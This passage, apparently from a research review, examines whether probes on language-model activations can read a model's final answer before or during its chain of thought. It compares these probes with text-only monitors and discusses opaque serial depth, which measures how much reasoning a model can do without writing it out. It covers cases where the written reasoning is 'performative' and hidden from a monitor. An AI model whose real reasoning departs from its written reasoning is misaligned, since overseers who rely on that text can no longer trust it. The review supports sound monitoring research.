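The probe did better in all six cases. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The smaller gaps could therefore be due to chance, but the overall pattern probably isn't. The activations seem to contain some information about success that BERT can't get from the text.

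That information may be only that a problem is hard. Afzal and colleagues also interrupted Llama-3.1-8B partway through its reasoning and told it to answer in two or three words if it already knew the answer. After 30% of the reasoning on olympiad problems, only 21 of 100 answers matched the model's answer when allowed to finish. Even after 99%, only 57 did, so the interruption must have caused many of the mismatches. Still, the experiment doesn't support reading the 76.4% as a sign that the model had its answers in advance.

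Difficulty accounts for much of what such probes find. On Kirin's logic questions, the number of proof steps and the length of the prompt gave an AUC of 0.686 on their own, compared with 0.758 for the activations. To hold difficulty fixed, Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. In 73 such pairs from a second set of questions, the probe gave the correct answer the higher score 74% of the time. This comparison is impossible at the last prompt token, because the activations there are the same for both answers. A study of the pre-reasoning state has to include measures of difficulty in its baseline instead.

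Difficulty can also inflate the score of a probe for the answer itself if the model's mistakes lean toward one answer. Otherwise, in a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each, knowing that the model will make a mistake doesn't tell you which answer it will give. For example, a model might call a sentence plausible whenever it doesn't recognize the athlete, and then a probe that detects unfamiliar names would predict "yes" fairly well. Counting the model's mistakes in each direction shows whether this could be happening.

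### The word about to be written

Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. If the name is also the final answer, a probe will detect it whether or not the model has settled on that answer. Han and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two cases.

Han and colleagues used DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles in which every candidate appears once in the same role, so no surface feature of the text identifies the right one. Qwen3.5-4B, with its thinking mode off, wrote its reasoning as ordinary text and solved 98.7% of the puzzles. They looked for places where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. At the token just before the wrong name, they trained the same kind of probe on two targets, the candidate named next (M) and the final answer (F). The two always differ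 at these positions, so a probe that detects only the upcoming word will predict M and fail on F.

The two accuracies need different baselines. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. M is never the right candidate, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right one would be correct 1/(K − 1) of the time. The emission gap compares how far each accuracy rises above its own baseline, averaged over the puzzles:

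Δ = [Acc(M) − mean of 1/(K − 1)] − [Acc(F) − mean of 1/K]

A gap of zero would mean that the probe predicts both targets equally well, relative to guessing. The table gives the results, with the guessing rates in brackets. (The accuracies are medians over three training runs, so the gaps don't follow from them exactly.)

| Model and task | Next candidate named | Final answer | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
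| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The evidence for Logical Deduction is weaker because some of those positions come after the model has named the answer. On DecisionDepth, accuracy for the final answer is slightly better than guessing, but with 353 puzzles the difference could be due to chance.

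The timing fits the same explanation. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote the answer in its conclusion, the probe predicted the answer correctly 18.2% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A researcher who probed only the last few tokens would have found a strong signal that mostly reflected the next word.

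The probe may have been insensitive to final answers. To test this, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the vector for the right candidate to each state, then retrained the probe. It recovered the answer 97.5% of the time with the signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% with no signal planted. So the probe would have found even a faint signal of this form, but the check can't rule out that the model represents its answer in some other form.

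The same team got the opposite result in a second experiment, where a probe predicted the final answer better than the next option letter in the text. Qwen3-8B answered MMLU exam questions with its thinking mode on, and an attention probe read all the tokens up to each position. The researchers again used only positions where the next letter differed from the final answer. The probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common letter by 0.230 for the next letter and 0.628 for the final answer. At positions before any option letter had appeared, the gain for the final answer was still 0.402. The gains for the two targets are not strictly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a question while the next letter keeps changing. The two experiments also used different models, tasks, probes and positions, so Han and colleagues can't say what reversed the result.

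All of these positions lie inside the reasoning. At the colon, the next word is the first word of the CoT, which is rarely "yes" or "no". The six sample responses that Cox and colleagues print from their steering experiments begin with phrases such as "Telling on people" or "We know the following", and none begins with a verdict. The confound should therefore be much weaker before the reasoning than in the middle of it.

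Some of this problem remains at the colon, because the state there may already hold material for the rest of the first sentence. If that sentence is going to call an action rude, a probe could pick up "rude". Leaving out responses whose first sentence contains a verdict would show whether the score depends on them. Researchers can also use the two-target design here by training a second probe at the colon to predict the first word of the reasoning, then checking whether the answer probe still works among questions whose reasoning starts with the same word.

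The confound is strongest when a model answers without reasoning, because the decision is then the very next token. *Why2Speak* reports an AUC of 0.997 in this setting. That score shows that the probe can detect a decision at this position, but not that the model made the decision any earlier than it had to.

### When the score is low

At the end of the DecisionDepth prompts, before any reasoning, the probe predicted Qwen3.5-4B's final answer 17.8% of the time, no better than guessing (18.0%). The model solves this task almost perfectly once it writes out its steps, so the low score suggests that the answer arises during the reasoning. But it may also mean that the probe tested for the wrong thing.

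Planted signals help decide between these readings. When Han and colleagues tested prompts from MMLU, their first probe represented each option by the content of its text. The options were so similar in meaning that the probe couldn't recover even a planted answer, so the researchers recorded the attempt as uninformative. They then gave each of the four option positions a fixed code. The new probe recovered 88.2% of answers planted at a tenth of full strength, but on the real activations it was right 26.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Han and colleagues report this as "not detected", the strongest conclusion the test supports.

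A linear probe can score low because the model encodes its answer in a way that the probe can't detect. Suppose one component of the activation vector is 0 when the model is going to say "no", and is 1 or −1 equally often when it is going to say "yes". The component determines the answer, but its average is 0 in both groups, so a difference-of-means probe can't detect the difference. A small neural network would detect it easily.

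If the information is spread over many tokens, an attention probe may find it, and Sarfati and colleagues describe two further ways to combine tokens. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all N tokens. Covariance pooling works with products:

φ(X) = (1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR)

The rows of X are the token vectors, and L and R are learned matrices that reduce each vector to k numbers. Each entry of the result is the average over all tokens of one number from XL multiplied by one from XR. These products let the probe detect that two features occur together, which a linear probe can't do. To study the model's state before it reasons, researchers have to restrict any such probe to the prompt tokens. The earlier problem also returns, because a probe that can multiply features could match an athlete's sport to an action by itself. If a more flexible probe succeeds where a linear one failed, researchers therefore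 need to run a control task before counting the result as evidence of an early answer.

A low score can also come from randomness in the model's sampling, which limits how well any probe can do, or from testing a probe on text that differs from its training data. *Why2Speak* used reconstructed three-line contexts for most of its tests, and a probe trained on these performed close to chance on complete conversations. New probes trained on complete conversations did detect a modest sign of the decision before the reasoning, beyond what could be predicted from the text alone. So the paper's main result, that there was almost no early decision, may hold only for the three-line contexts.

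## Which tasks show an early answer

Cox and colleagues found that a probe's score at the colon depended more on the task than on the model. Each cell below gives the probe's AUC, followed in brackets by the model's percent accuracy without and with a chain of thought.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social Chemistry | Sports | Logical Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (73 → 77) | 0.996 (79 → 81) | 0.924 (67 → 76) | 0.688 (62 → 62) |
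| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (87 → 88) | 0.996 (90 → 89) | 0.956 (78 → 89) | 0.878 (65 → 90) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (78 → 67) | 0.993 (86 → 85) | 0.808 (66 → 74) | 0.707 (64 → 68) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (79 → 79) | 0.998 (88 → 87) | 0.903 (70 → 81) | 0.690 (72 → 83) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (75 → 87) | 0.998 (87 → 86) | 0.961 (80 → 87) | 0.778 (78 → 89) |
| Average | 0.996 (78 → 80) | 0.996 (86 → 86) | 0.910 (72 → 82) | 0.748 (69 → 78) |

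On Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, the CoT hardly changed average accuracy, and the probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly. On the sports questions and Logical Deduction, the CoT raised average accuracy by more than nine points, and the probes predicted the answer less accurately. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out their answers to Logical Deduction during the CoT.

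The relationship is loose, though, with a correlation of only about −0.3 between the gain in accuracy and the AUC across all 20 combinations of model and task. The CoT helped about as much on the sports questions as on Logical Deduction (9.4 and 9.7 points), yet the sports probes did much better. Within Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most (24 points) and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. A weak model may change its answer because of mistakes or random word choices in its reasoning, which lowers the AUC without improving the answers.

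Logical Deduction also mixes easy questions with harder ones. One question states that limes are the cheapest of three fruits and then asks whether limes are the cheapest, so the model only has to find the matching sentence. Another states that a jeep is older than a wagon and a sports car is older than the jeep, then asks whether the sports car is the newest, so the model has to combine two sentences. An AUC of 0.78 could be an average over easy questions with an early answer and harder ones without. Scoring the two kinds separately would test this explanation.

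A model may not need its written steps even when the AUC at the colon is low. For Qwen 2.5 3B on Logical Deduction, the AUC was 0.690, but replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed none of a sample of 50 correct answers. The model could evidently work out the answer once it had to give one.

### Arithmetic in several steps

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that seem to need written steps, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The letters, digits and plus or minus signs vary, but every value is a single digit. Given three worked examples that show how to write out the steps, eight of the nine models solve at least 98% of the problems at every level of difficulty.

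All problems at one level have the same layout, so a given token plays the same role in each. This allowed the researchers to train a separate linear probe for every combination of token, layer and variable. Each probe chooses among the ten digits. It learns from 10,000 problems and faces 2,000 new ones. Kudo and colleagues count a value as computed at the first token where the probe on the best layer is more than 90% accurate:

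t*(v) = min { t : max over layers l of acc(t, l, v) > 0.9 }

Here acc(t, l, v) is the accuracy of the probe for variable v at token t and layer l. The reasoning starts at t = 0, so a negative t* means the value was readable while the model was still processing the prompt.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The accuracies are the best that any probe reached before or during the CoT.

| Level | Example | Steps to the answer | Final answer, before CoT (%) | Final answer, during CoT (%) | One-step sub-answer, before CoT (%) |
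|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | 1 | 35.8 | 100 | none |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | 2 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 49.2 (A) |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | 2 | 17.9 | 97.4 | 50.5 (B) |
| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | 2 | 17.2 | 100 | 47.7 (B) |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | 3 | 18.1 | 100 | 50.6 (C) |

The 17.9% accuracy is probably not a trace of the answer, even though guessing would be right only 10% of the time if all ten digits were equally common. At Level 3, five of the nine models have exactly the same accuracy before the CoT, 17.8%, which would be unlikely unless the probes on all five had learned to predict the most common digit every time.

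Probe scores for the one-step sub-answers are clearly above that rate. Across the nine models, the best probe for B at Level 3 reached between 28.9% and 67.4% before the CoT. The scores peaked in the second half of "B = 2 + 3", while the model was processing the sum. These figures are the best over every token in the prompt, so a probe restricted to the last prompt token, like the one Cox and colleagues used, could not do better.

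### One problem, token by token

In Kudo and colleagues' Level 3 results for Qwen2.5-7B, the probe that reads B first passes 90% at token 16, and the probe that reads A first does so at token 36. The numbering fits a tokenizer that treats the space before each digit as a separate token.

| Text | Tokens | What the probes find |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? (the prompt) | below 0 | B at 50.5% at best, A at 17.9% |
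| A = 1 + B, | 0 to 6 | Neither value above 90% |
| B = 2 + 3, | 7 to 14 | Neither value above 90% |
| B = 5, | 15 to 19 | B passes 90% at the equals sign |
| A = 1 + B, | 20 to 26 | A still below 90% |
| A = 1 + 5, | 27 to 34 | A still below 90% |
| A = 6 | 35 to 38 | A passes 90% at the equals sign |

The model copies the two equations from the prompt in its first 15 tokens. It has enough information to work out B, but the probe finds B reliably only when the model is about to write "5". Similarly, A becomes readable only after the model has written "1 + 5" and is about to write the result.

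Because each value becomes readable just before the model writes it, the probes may be detecting the upcoming word, as in Han and colleagues' experiments. That matters less here. If the model writes the correct "5" and the probes couldn't read the value earlier, the model most likely worked it out at about that point. The activations could also have held the value earlier in a form that a linear probe can't read.

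### An earlier version with the opposite result

*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), an earlier version of the same study, reported that models solve single-step subproblems before the chain of thought begins. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B and come from the study's April 2025 revision and final version.

| Value | Steps needed | Before CoT, earlier version (%) | Before CoT, final version (%) |
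|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, A | 1 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| Level 2, A | 1 | 100 | 49.2 |
| Level 3, B | 1 | 99.7 | 50.5 |
| Level 4, C (not needed for the answer) | 1 | 99.1 | 43.7 |
| Level 3, A | 2 | 54.7 | 17.9 |
| Level 5, A | 3 | 25.1 | 18.1 |

In the final version, no test problem contains a sum or difference, such as "1 + 2", that occurs in a training problem. Kudo and colleagues added this restriction to stop the probes from memorizing answers. The earlier version required only that no complete problem occur twice, so "2 + 3" could appear in both sets with different letters around it. Only 110 sums and differences have single-digit operands and results, so each would occur about 90 times in 10,000 training problems. A probe could learn to label states containing "2 + 3" as 5, whether or not the model had done the sum. The two versions describe the same levels, models and type of probe,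 so the new split is the most likely cause of the drop.

Even the remaining 50% may not all be the model's own work. A linear probe can't compare two sports, but it can add two digits. Suppose the activations record the digits a and b as plain quantities. The probe can then give each possible answer s the score

score(s) = 2s(a + b) − s²

which is linear in a and b. For 2 + 3, the score is 24 for s = 4, 25 for s = 5 and 24 for s = 6, so the probe picks 5. Kudo and colleagues cite evidence that language models do encode the values of numbers linearly. Separating the expressions prevents memorization, but it wouldn't stop a probe from adding.

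The new data also reversed the interpretation of Level 4, where the answer doesn't depend on C. The earlier version concluded that models calculate every variable and then ignore the ones they don't need, while the final version suggests that models avoid calculating unneeded variables. The probe scores before the CoT give little support for this, since they were 43.7% for the unneeded C and 47.7% for the necessary B. The large difference arises later, when the model writes out B and never mentions C.

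### Why the two studies are compatible

Cox and colleagues could read most answers before the reasoning, while Kudo and colleagues could read almost none. Part of the difference is in the scoring, since a probe has to separate only two groups for yes-or-no answers but ten for digits. If the activations indicated only roughly that A is large, that would help a good deal in predicting whether A is more than 4, but it would leave several digits to choose from.

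A threshold of 90% accuracy is also stricter than an AUC of 0.90. If the probe scores for "yes" and "no" follow two bell curves of equal width, and both answers are equally common, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to an accuracy of about 82% at the best cutoff, and 90% accuracy requires an AUC of about 0.965. The highest AUC for the sports questions at the colon is 0.961, so none of the five models would count as having computed its answers to them at that point. The answers to Anachronisms and Social Chemistry would still meet the threshold.

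The tasks also differ. Kudo and colleagues point out that a model can answer the sports questions from factual or commonsense knowledge, without working through any steps. Logical Deduction is closer to arithmetic, and Cox and colleagues' probes also performed poorly on it. Boppana and colleagues found a similar contrast in reasoning models between general exam questions and graduate-level science questions.

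A researcher could find out how much of the gap comes from the scoring by asking yes-or-no questions about the arithmetic problems and calculating an AUC at the last prompt token. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the gap comes mainly from the kind of task.

### How many steps fit into one pass

Almost all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B). At each layer, an attention head can bring in only what earlier tokens' vectors contained at lower layers, so a calculation that uses the result of another has to happen in a higher layer. In the Level 3 problem, the model needs B = 5 in some layer before a higher layer can add 1 to it.

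A longer prompt doesn't relax this limit, because it only adds vectors that the model processes in parallel, and each still passes through only 28 layers. Writing out an intermediate result does relax it, because a written "5" is fed back in at the first layer, which makes all 28 layers available for the next step.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument precise. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without an interpretable intermediate step such as a chain of thought. The paper gives upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models and provides a program that calculates them for other networks. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a version that a developer can calculate before training. Prompting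 and ordinary reinforcement learning don't change it. Across open-weight models, it closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years.

Other architectures can raise the limit on serial depth much faster. DiffusionGemma produces text by refining it over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret the information carried from one pass to the next, and at 1.1 times if they can.

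These bounds are upper limits on what a model could compute, and two additions need far fewer than 28 layers. Kudo and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B worked examples that state the answer with no steps, and it still solved 77.8% of the Level 3 problems. So in most cases it could have worked out A without writing anything, but it apparently didn't do so in advance when the worked examples contained steps.

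The activations before the output also changed. The best probe for A reached 40.8% when the model had to answer immediately and 17.9% when it was going to write out its steps. The computation a model has done by the end of the prompt seems to depend partly on what it is about to write.

No probe in this experiment passed the 90% threshold, even after the model had begun its answer. Kudo and colleagues take this as a sign that when a model can't solve a problem, its activations don't contain a readable answer either. However, they trained the probes to predict the correct value, and the model's own answer was correct only 77.8% of the time, so even a probe that read the model's answer perfectly would have missed the threshold.

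How the steps depend on one another also affects what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. The training data contained every individual fact, but questions that combined facts covered only 90% of the entities. The researchers tested the models on combined questions about the other 10%.

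| Task | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Find which of three entities has the highest or lowest value | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Sort three entities by a value | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Follow two links (the city where Alice's employer is based) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A model can look up three people's heights at once to compare them, but it has to identify the employer before it can look up the employer's city. Twelve layers should be enough for two lookups, so depth alone doesn't explain the complete failure. A likely reason is that a model stores its facts in particular layers. If it identifies the employer only in an upper layer, the vector may already have passed the layers that store the employer's city.

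The sports questions resemble the comparison task because a model can look up the two sports in parallel. That may be why the probes found an early answer more often on the sports questions than on Logical Deduction.

### Frontier models without written reasoning

The models in these experiments are small, and the best current models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...* (Subramani, September 2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts that required an immediate answer. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every response.

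Four of the prompts ask for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after the inventor, and the city becomes harder to identify with each row of the table.

| How the prompt identifies the city | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| The last national capital downstream on the Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 |
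| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20 | 0 |

Subramani ran the Danube and Ulm prompts 50 times on each model, so the difference between 70% and 62% could be due to chance. The other two prompts had 20 runs each. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, though both failed completely at decoding a scrambled message. Subramani roughly estimates that when some steps need fairly rare facts, Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol two or three.

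The test was informal. Subramani wrote the prompts and selected the most instructive ones, including these four. A model might also skip a step by association, such as by linking Ulm directly to the capitals on the Danube. Subramani thinks this is unlikely for most of the questions, and no longer strongly suspects that Astra had seen them in training, because Subramani made up many of them.

The cause of the improvement is uncertain. Forkast, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that Astra uses "recurrent depth", passing its vectors through some of the layers more than once. According to Subramani, this still leaves Astra's serial depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, too small a difference for the number of operations alone to explain the results. Subramani suggests that repeating layers gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers, which would remove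 the obstacle that the small transformers seem to have met on two-step lookups. Subramani also reports that OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence.

Whether a task needs written reasoning therefore depends on the model as well as the task. A researcher who picks a task because small models can't do it without a CoT has to check that each new model can't either, using worked examples that match the format.

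## Reading the answer of reasoning models before and during their thinking

Most of the models discussed so far write a few sentences before they answer, but reasoning models write far more. On the questions in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Qwen3-32B's thinking averaged over 7,000 tokens. The model picks each token partly at random, and any of them can change the direction of the reasoning. A probe on the pre-reasoning state can't predict which direction a particular run will take. Longer thinking gives runs more chances to diverge, but it also gives the model more chances to catch a mistake and return to the same answer.

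The effect of training is also hard to predict. Training might reduce how much of the answer is present before the thinking begins. But Cox and colleagues argue that working everything out again is inefficient when a model is already confident, so training might also favour brief reasoning, or reasoning that the model disregards when it conflicts with a confident first answer.

### Three ways to read the same thinking

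Boppana and colleagues studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option questions. They tested their probes on 528 questions from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and 157 from GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At each step of the thinking, they tried to predict the model's final letter in three ways:

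- An attention probe read the activations of all the tokens so far.
- A forced answer came from the model itself, after the researchers cut off its thinking.
- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far. Its instructions were to infer which option the model was leaning towards, without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if there was no clear sign.

If the probe can predict the answer and the monitor can't, the activations contain an answer that is not yet in the text. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning "performative" when this happens.

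On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of thinking in both models, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses (41%), the probe was at least 90% confident of an answer at the first step and stayed that confident to the end. For GPT-OSS, this happened in 124 of 514 responses (24%). The DeepSeek-R1 probe's confidence closely matched how often it was right, so these early readings were mostly correct.

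On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower. Boppana and colleagues describe the starting accuracy as around chance, but another of their results suggests it was somewhat better for DeepSeek-R1. At the start of the thinking, the probe and the forced answer were wrong together 40% of the time, whereas two independent random guesses among four options would both be wrong 56% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 therefore seems to have had some early information about its answers even on these questions.

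To compare the tasks, the researchers measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose during the thinking and took the difference between these rates.

| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

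If the slopes are per full length of the thinking, and the monitor gains faster throughout, a difference of 0.417 means the monitor closed about 42 percentage points of its gap with the probe from start to finish. A difference near zero means the gap hardly changed, but the gap could still be large, since a probe that stayed 30 points ahead throughout would also give a difference of zero. For DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, though, all three accuracies started low and rose together, as one would expect if the model worked out its answers as it wrote.

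GPT-OSS fits this pattern less well, since its difference on GPQA-Diamond is still about half of that on MMLU-Redux. The researchers trained their probes only on MMLU-Redux, and the GPT-OSS probe transferred badly to GPQA-Diamond, where its accuracy averaged 51% over the whole response, compared with 68% for DeepSeek-R1. But this probably doesn't explain the difference, because forced answers need no training and show a similar one. So even on hard questions, the activations can reveal the answer before the text does.

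The size of the gap also depends on the monitor, which was instructed that "N/A" was better than guessing too early. A monitor that guessed more readily would probably have named the right option sooner, and the same reasoning would then have looked less performative.

### How far to trust the early readings

Boppana and colleagues report no text baseline, but they did train an attention probe on random labels. It was right 28% of the time, about the same as guessing. They conclude that their probes read out information instead of computing it. However, this control can't show how much a probe could learn from the wording of the questions.

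The probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers better than chance while the model was still processing the question, and in GPT-OSS even probes on the first few layers had some success. Probes this early may have picked up surface cues, such as the longest option tending to be right. Such cues are unlikely to explain most of the accuracy on MMLU-Redux, because its questions cover 57 subjects and a small probe has little chance to learn the facts. The forced answers, which don't involve a probe, were also accurate early.

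Forcing a reasoning model to answer early does not always stop its reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the marker that ends the thinking partway through the reasoning of four models, then let them continue. Sometimes a model kept reasoning where its answer should have been and later produced the marker again. Averaged over five sets of problems, this happened in 1% to 34% of responses, depending on the model and the rule for choosing where to stop.

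The problem was worse when the cut came early. For one model with 14 billion parameters on maths problems, the rate was low when the cut removed less than a fifth of the thinking and about 40% when it removed more than nine-tenths. It was zero when the model ended its thinking on its own. Forcing an answer at the very start removes all the thinking, so the problem is probably worst there. Boppana and colleagues supplied the start of an answer field and read only the next token, so the model had no chance to carry on reasoning. Still, if a model hasn't switched from reasoning to answering, the probabilities it assigns to the letters may poorly predict the answer it would have given.

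### One token or many

Boppana and colleagues' linear probe on single tokens did much worse than their attention probe, beating chance only slightly, in the later layers and towards the end of the response. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when predicting whether seven reasoning models would give a harmful response. Across four kinds of training data, probes on the last token had an average AUC of 0.720, compared with 0.925 for probes that took the maximum of each feature over all tokens.

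Single-token probes are unstable. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran one along the whole response, its estimated probability changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. The training data also matter. When they trained the probes on the models' own reasoning and responses, about half of the gap disappeared, and the averages were 0.855 for the last token and 0.960 for the maximum.

Reading several recent tokens may not be enough either. Han and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with an attention probe limited to the last 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the thinking, the probe predicted the final answer letter correctly 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. By the end of the thinking, its accuracy was 91.5%. Boppana and colleagues used the same model and nearly the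 same questions, but their probe had access to all the preceding text, and its accuracy averaged 64.5% over the response. They also trained it on several times as many questions, so the additional text may not be the only cause of the difference.

In their later experiment on Qwen3-8B, Han and colleagues let the probe read everything up to each position. For 242 questions, they had readings from both before and after the model first mentioned its final answer. The probe was right 73% of the time before that mention and 90% after it. Repeating the last letter mentioned in the text did much worse, so the probe wasn't just copying.

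Single-token probes at the last prompt token could still work, because a probe can specialize in one fixed position even if it would fail on most others.

### Larger models seem to have answers earlier

Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table shows the accuracy of each model's best probe on MMLU-Redux, averaged over all positions in the response.

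| Model | Parameters | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 1.5 billion | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 7 billion | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 14 billion | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 32 billion | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 88.0 |

These averages include the end of the thinking, where the answer is easy to predict for every model, so the underlying curves are more informative about the start. For the smallest model, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. For the three middle sizes, it began higher, stayed flat for a long time and then rose. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, it was accurate almost immediately. The researchers attribute this to larger models knowing more of the answers without having to reason.

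That is plausible for questions that test recall, but the comparison doesn't isolate size. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, while the smaller models are Qwen2.5 models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter models are the most alike, and their results were similar at the start of the thinking. The probes for the 14 and 32 billion models were also unreliable, and the probes for most layers of the 14 billion model failed. The researchers chose the training settings mainly by experimenting on DeepSeek-R1, so some of the trend may come from its probes being better tuned. They left GPQA-Diamond out of this comparison because it was so hard for the small models that they tended to give the same letter as their answer.

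### Deciding whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues read a different kind of decision at the last token before the thinking. Their models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, received a request and descriptions of software tools, and had to either call a tool or respond without one. In one example, the user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. After thinking, the model responds that it can't play the song.

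The researchers used two benchmarks. In When2Call, about 57% of the questions call for a tool, and in the rest the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. They built the second from two parts of BFCL, a collection of tool-use problems. The tools fit the request in only one of the parts. For each model and benchmark, they trained logistic regression probes at nine positions from just before the thinking to just after it, and tested them by cross-validation.

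Before the thinking began, the best probe had an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. The AUC then fell, reaching its lowest point about 5% of the way through the thinking, and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The decision the probe read before the thinking matched the one it read at the end more than 80% of the time. If the models called a tool on 57% of questions, two unrelated sets of decisions with that frequency would match about 51% of the time. The early reading was therefore informative about the final decision, but up to a fifth of the readings changed, because the probe made an error or the model changed its decision.

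Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking causes the dip by introducing doubt or forcing the model to check its choice. The dip could also come from the change in token position. Each probe reads a single token, and the token 5% of the way through the thinking might be any word in a sentence that restates the request. Later tokens would be easier to read if the model had already written which tool it intends to use. A probe that pools over all the tokens so far would distinguish between these explanations, because it would still have access to the end of the prompt. If the pooled probe's performance also dipped, the thinking would be the more likely cause.

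The study reports no text baseline, and in both benchmarks the wording of the prompt could reveal the decision. In When2Call, the list of tools can be empty, and a model with no tools can't sensibly call one. In the BFCL data, the two decisions largely correspond to different source collections, so a probe could succeed by recognizing where a prompt came from. *Why2Speak* found this problem in its own mixed data. The AUCs above 0.9 therefore show only that the decision is predictable before the thinking.

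The task may also need little thinking. Deciding whether a volume control can play a song is more like judging whether an action is appropriate than solving a logic puzzle, and instruction-tuned models had early answers to questions about whether an action is appropriate.

### GPT-OSS 20B on the yes-or-no tasks

Cox and colleagues made a fairer comparison between the two kinds of model by repeating their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, with the same four tasks and difference-of-means probes. At the last token before the reasoning, the AUC was above 0.9 on Anachronisms, but considerably lower than in the instruction-tuned models on Social Chemistry, the sports questions and Logical Deduction.

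The result for Social Chemistry is the most surprising, because the instruction-tuned models had near-perfect AUCs there and gained nothing from reasoning. Cox and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model mostly reaches its answer in its chain of thought. The probe still did well only on Anachronisms, the task where single words reveal the most about the answer. Even on Anachronisms, steering had little effect in GPT-OSS 20B.

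It isn't yet clear that training on reasoning caused the drop in AUC, because GPT-OSS 20B also differs from the Gemma and Qwen models in developer and architecture, and it has no instruction-tuned counterpart to compare it with. The best comparison would use one model with its thinking mode on and off, or before and after reinforcement learning.

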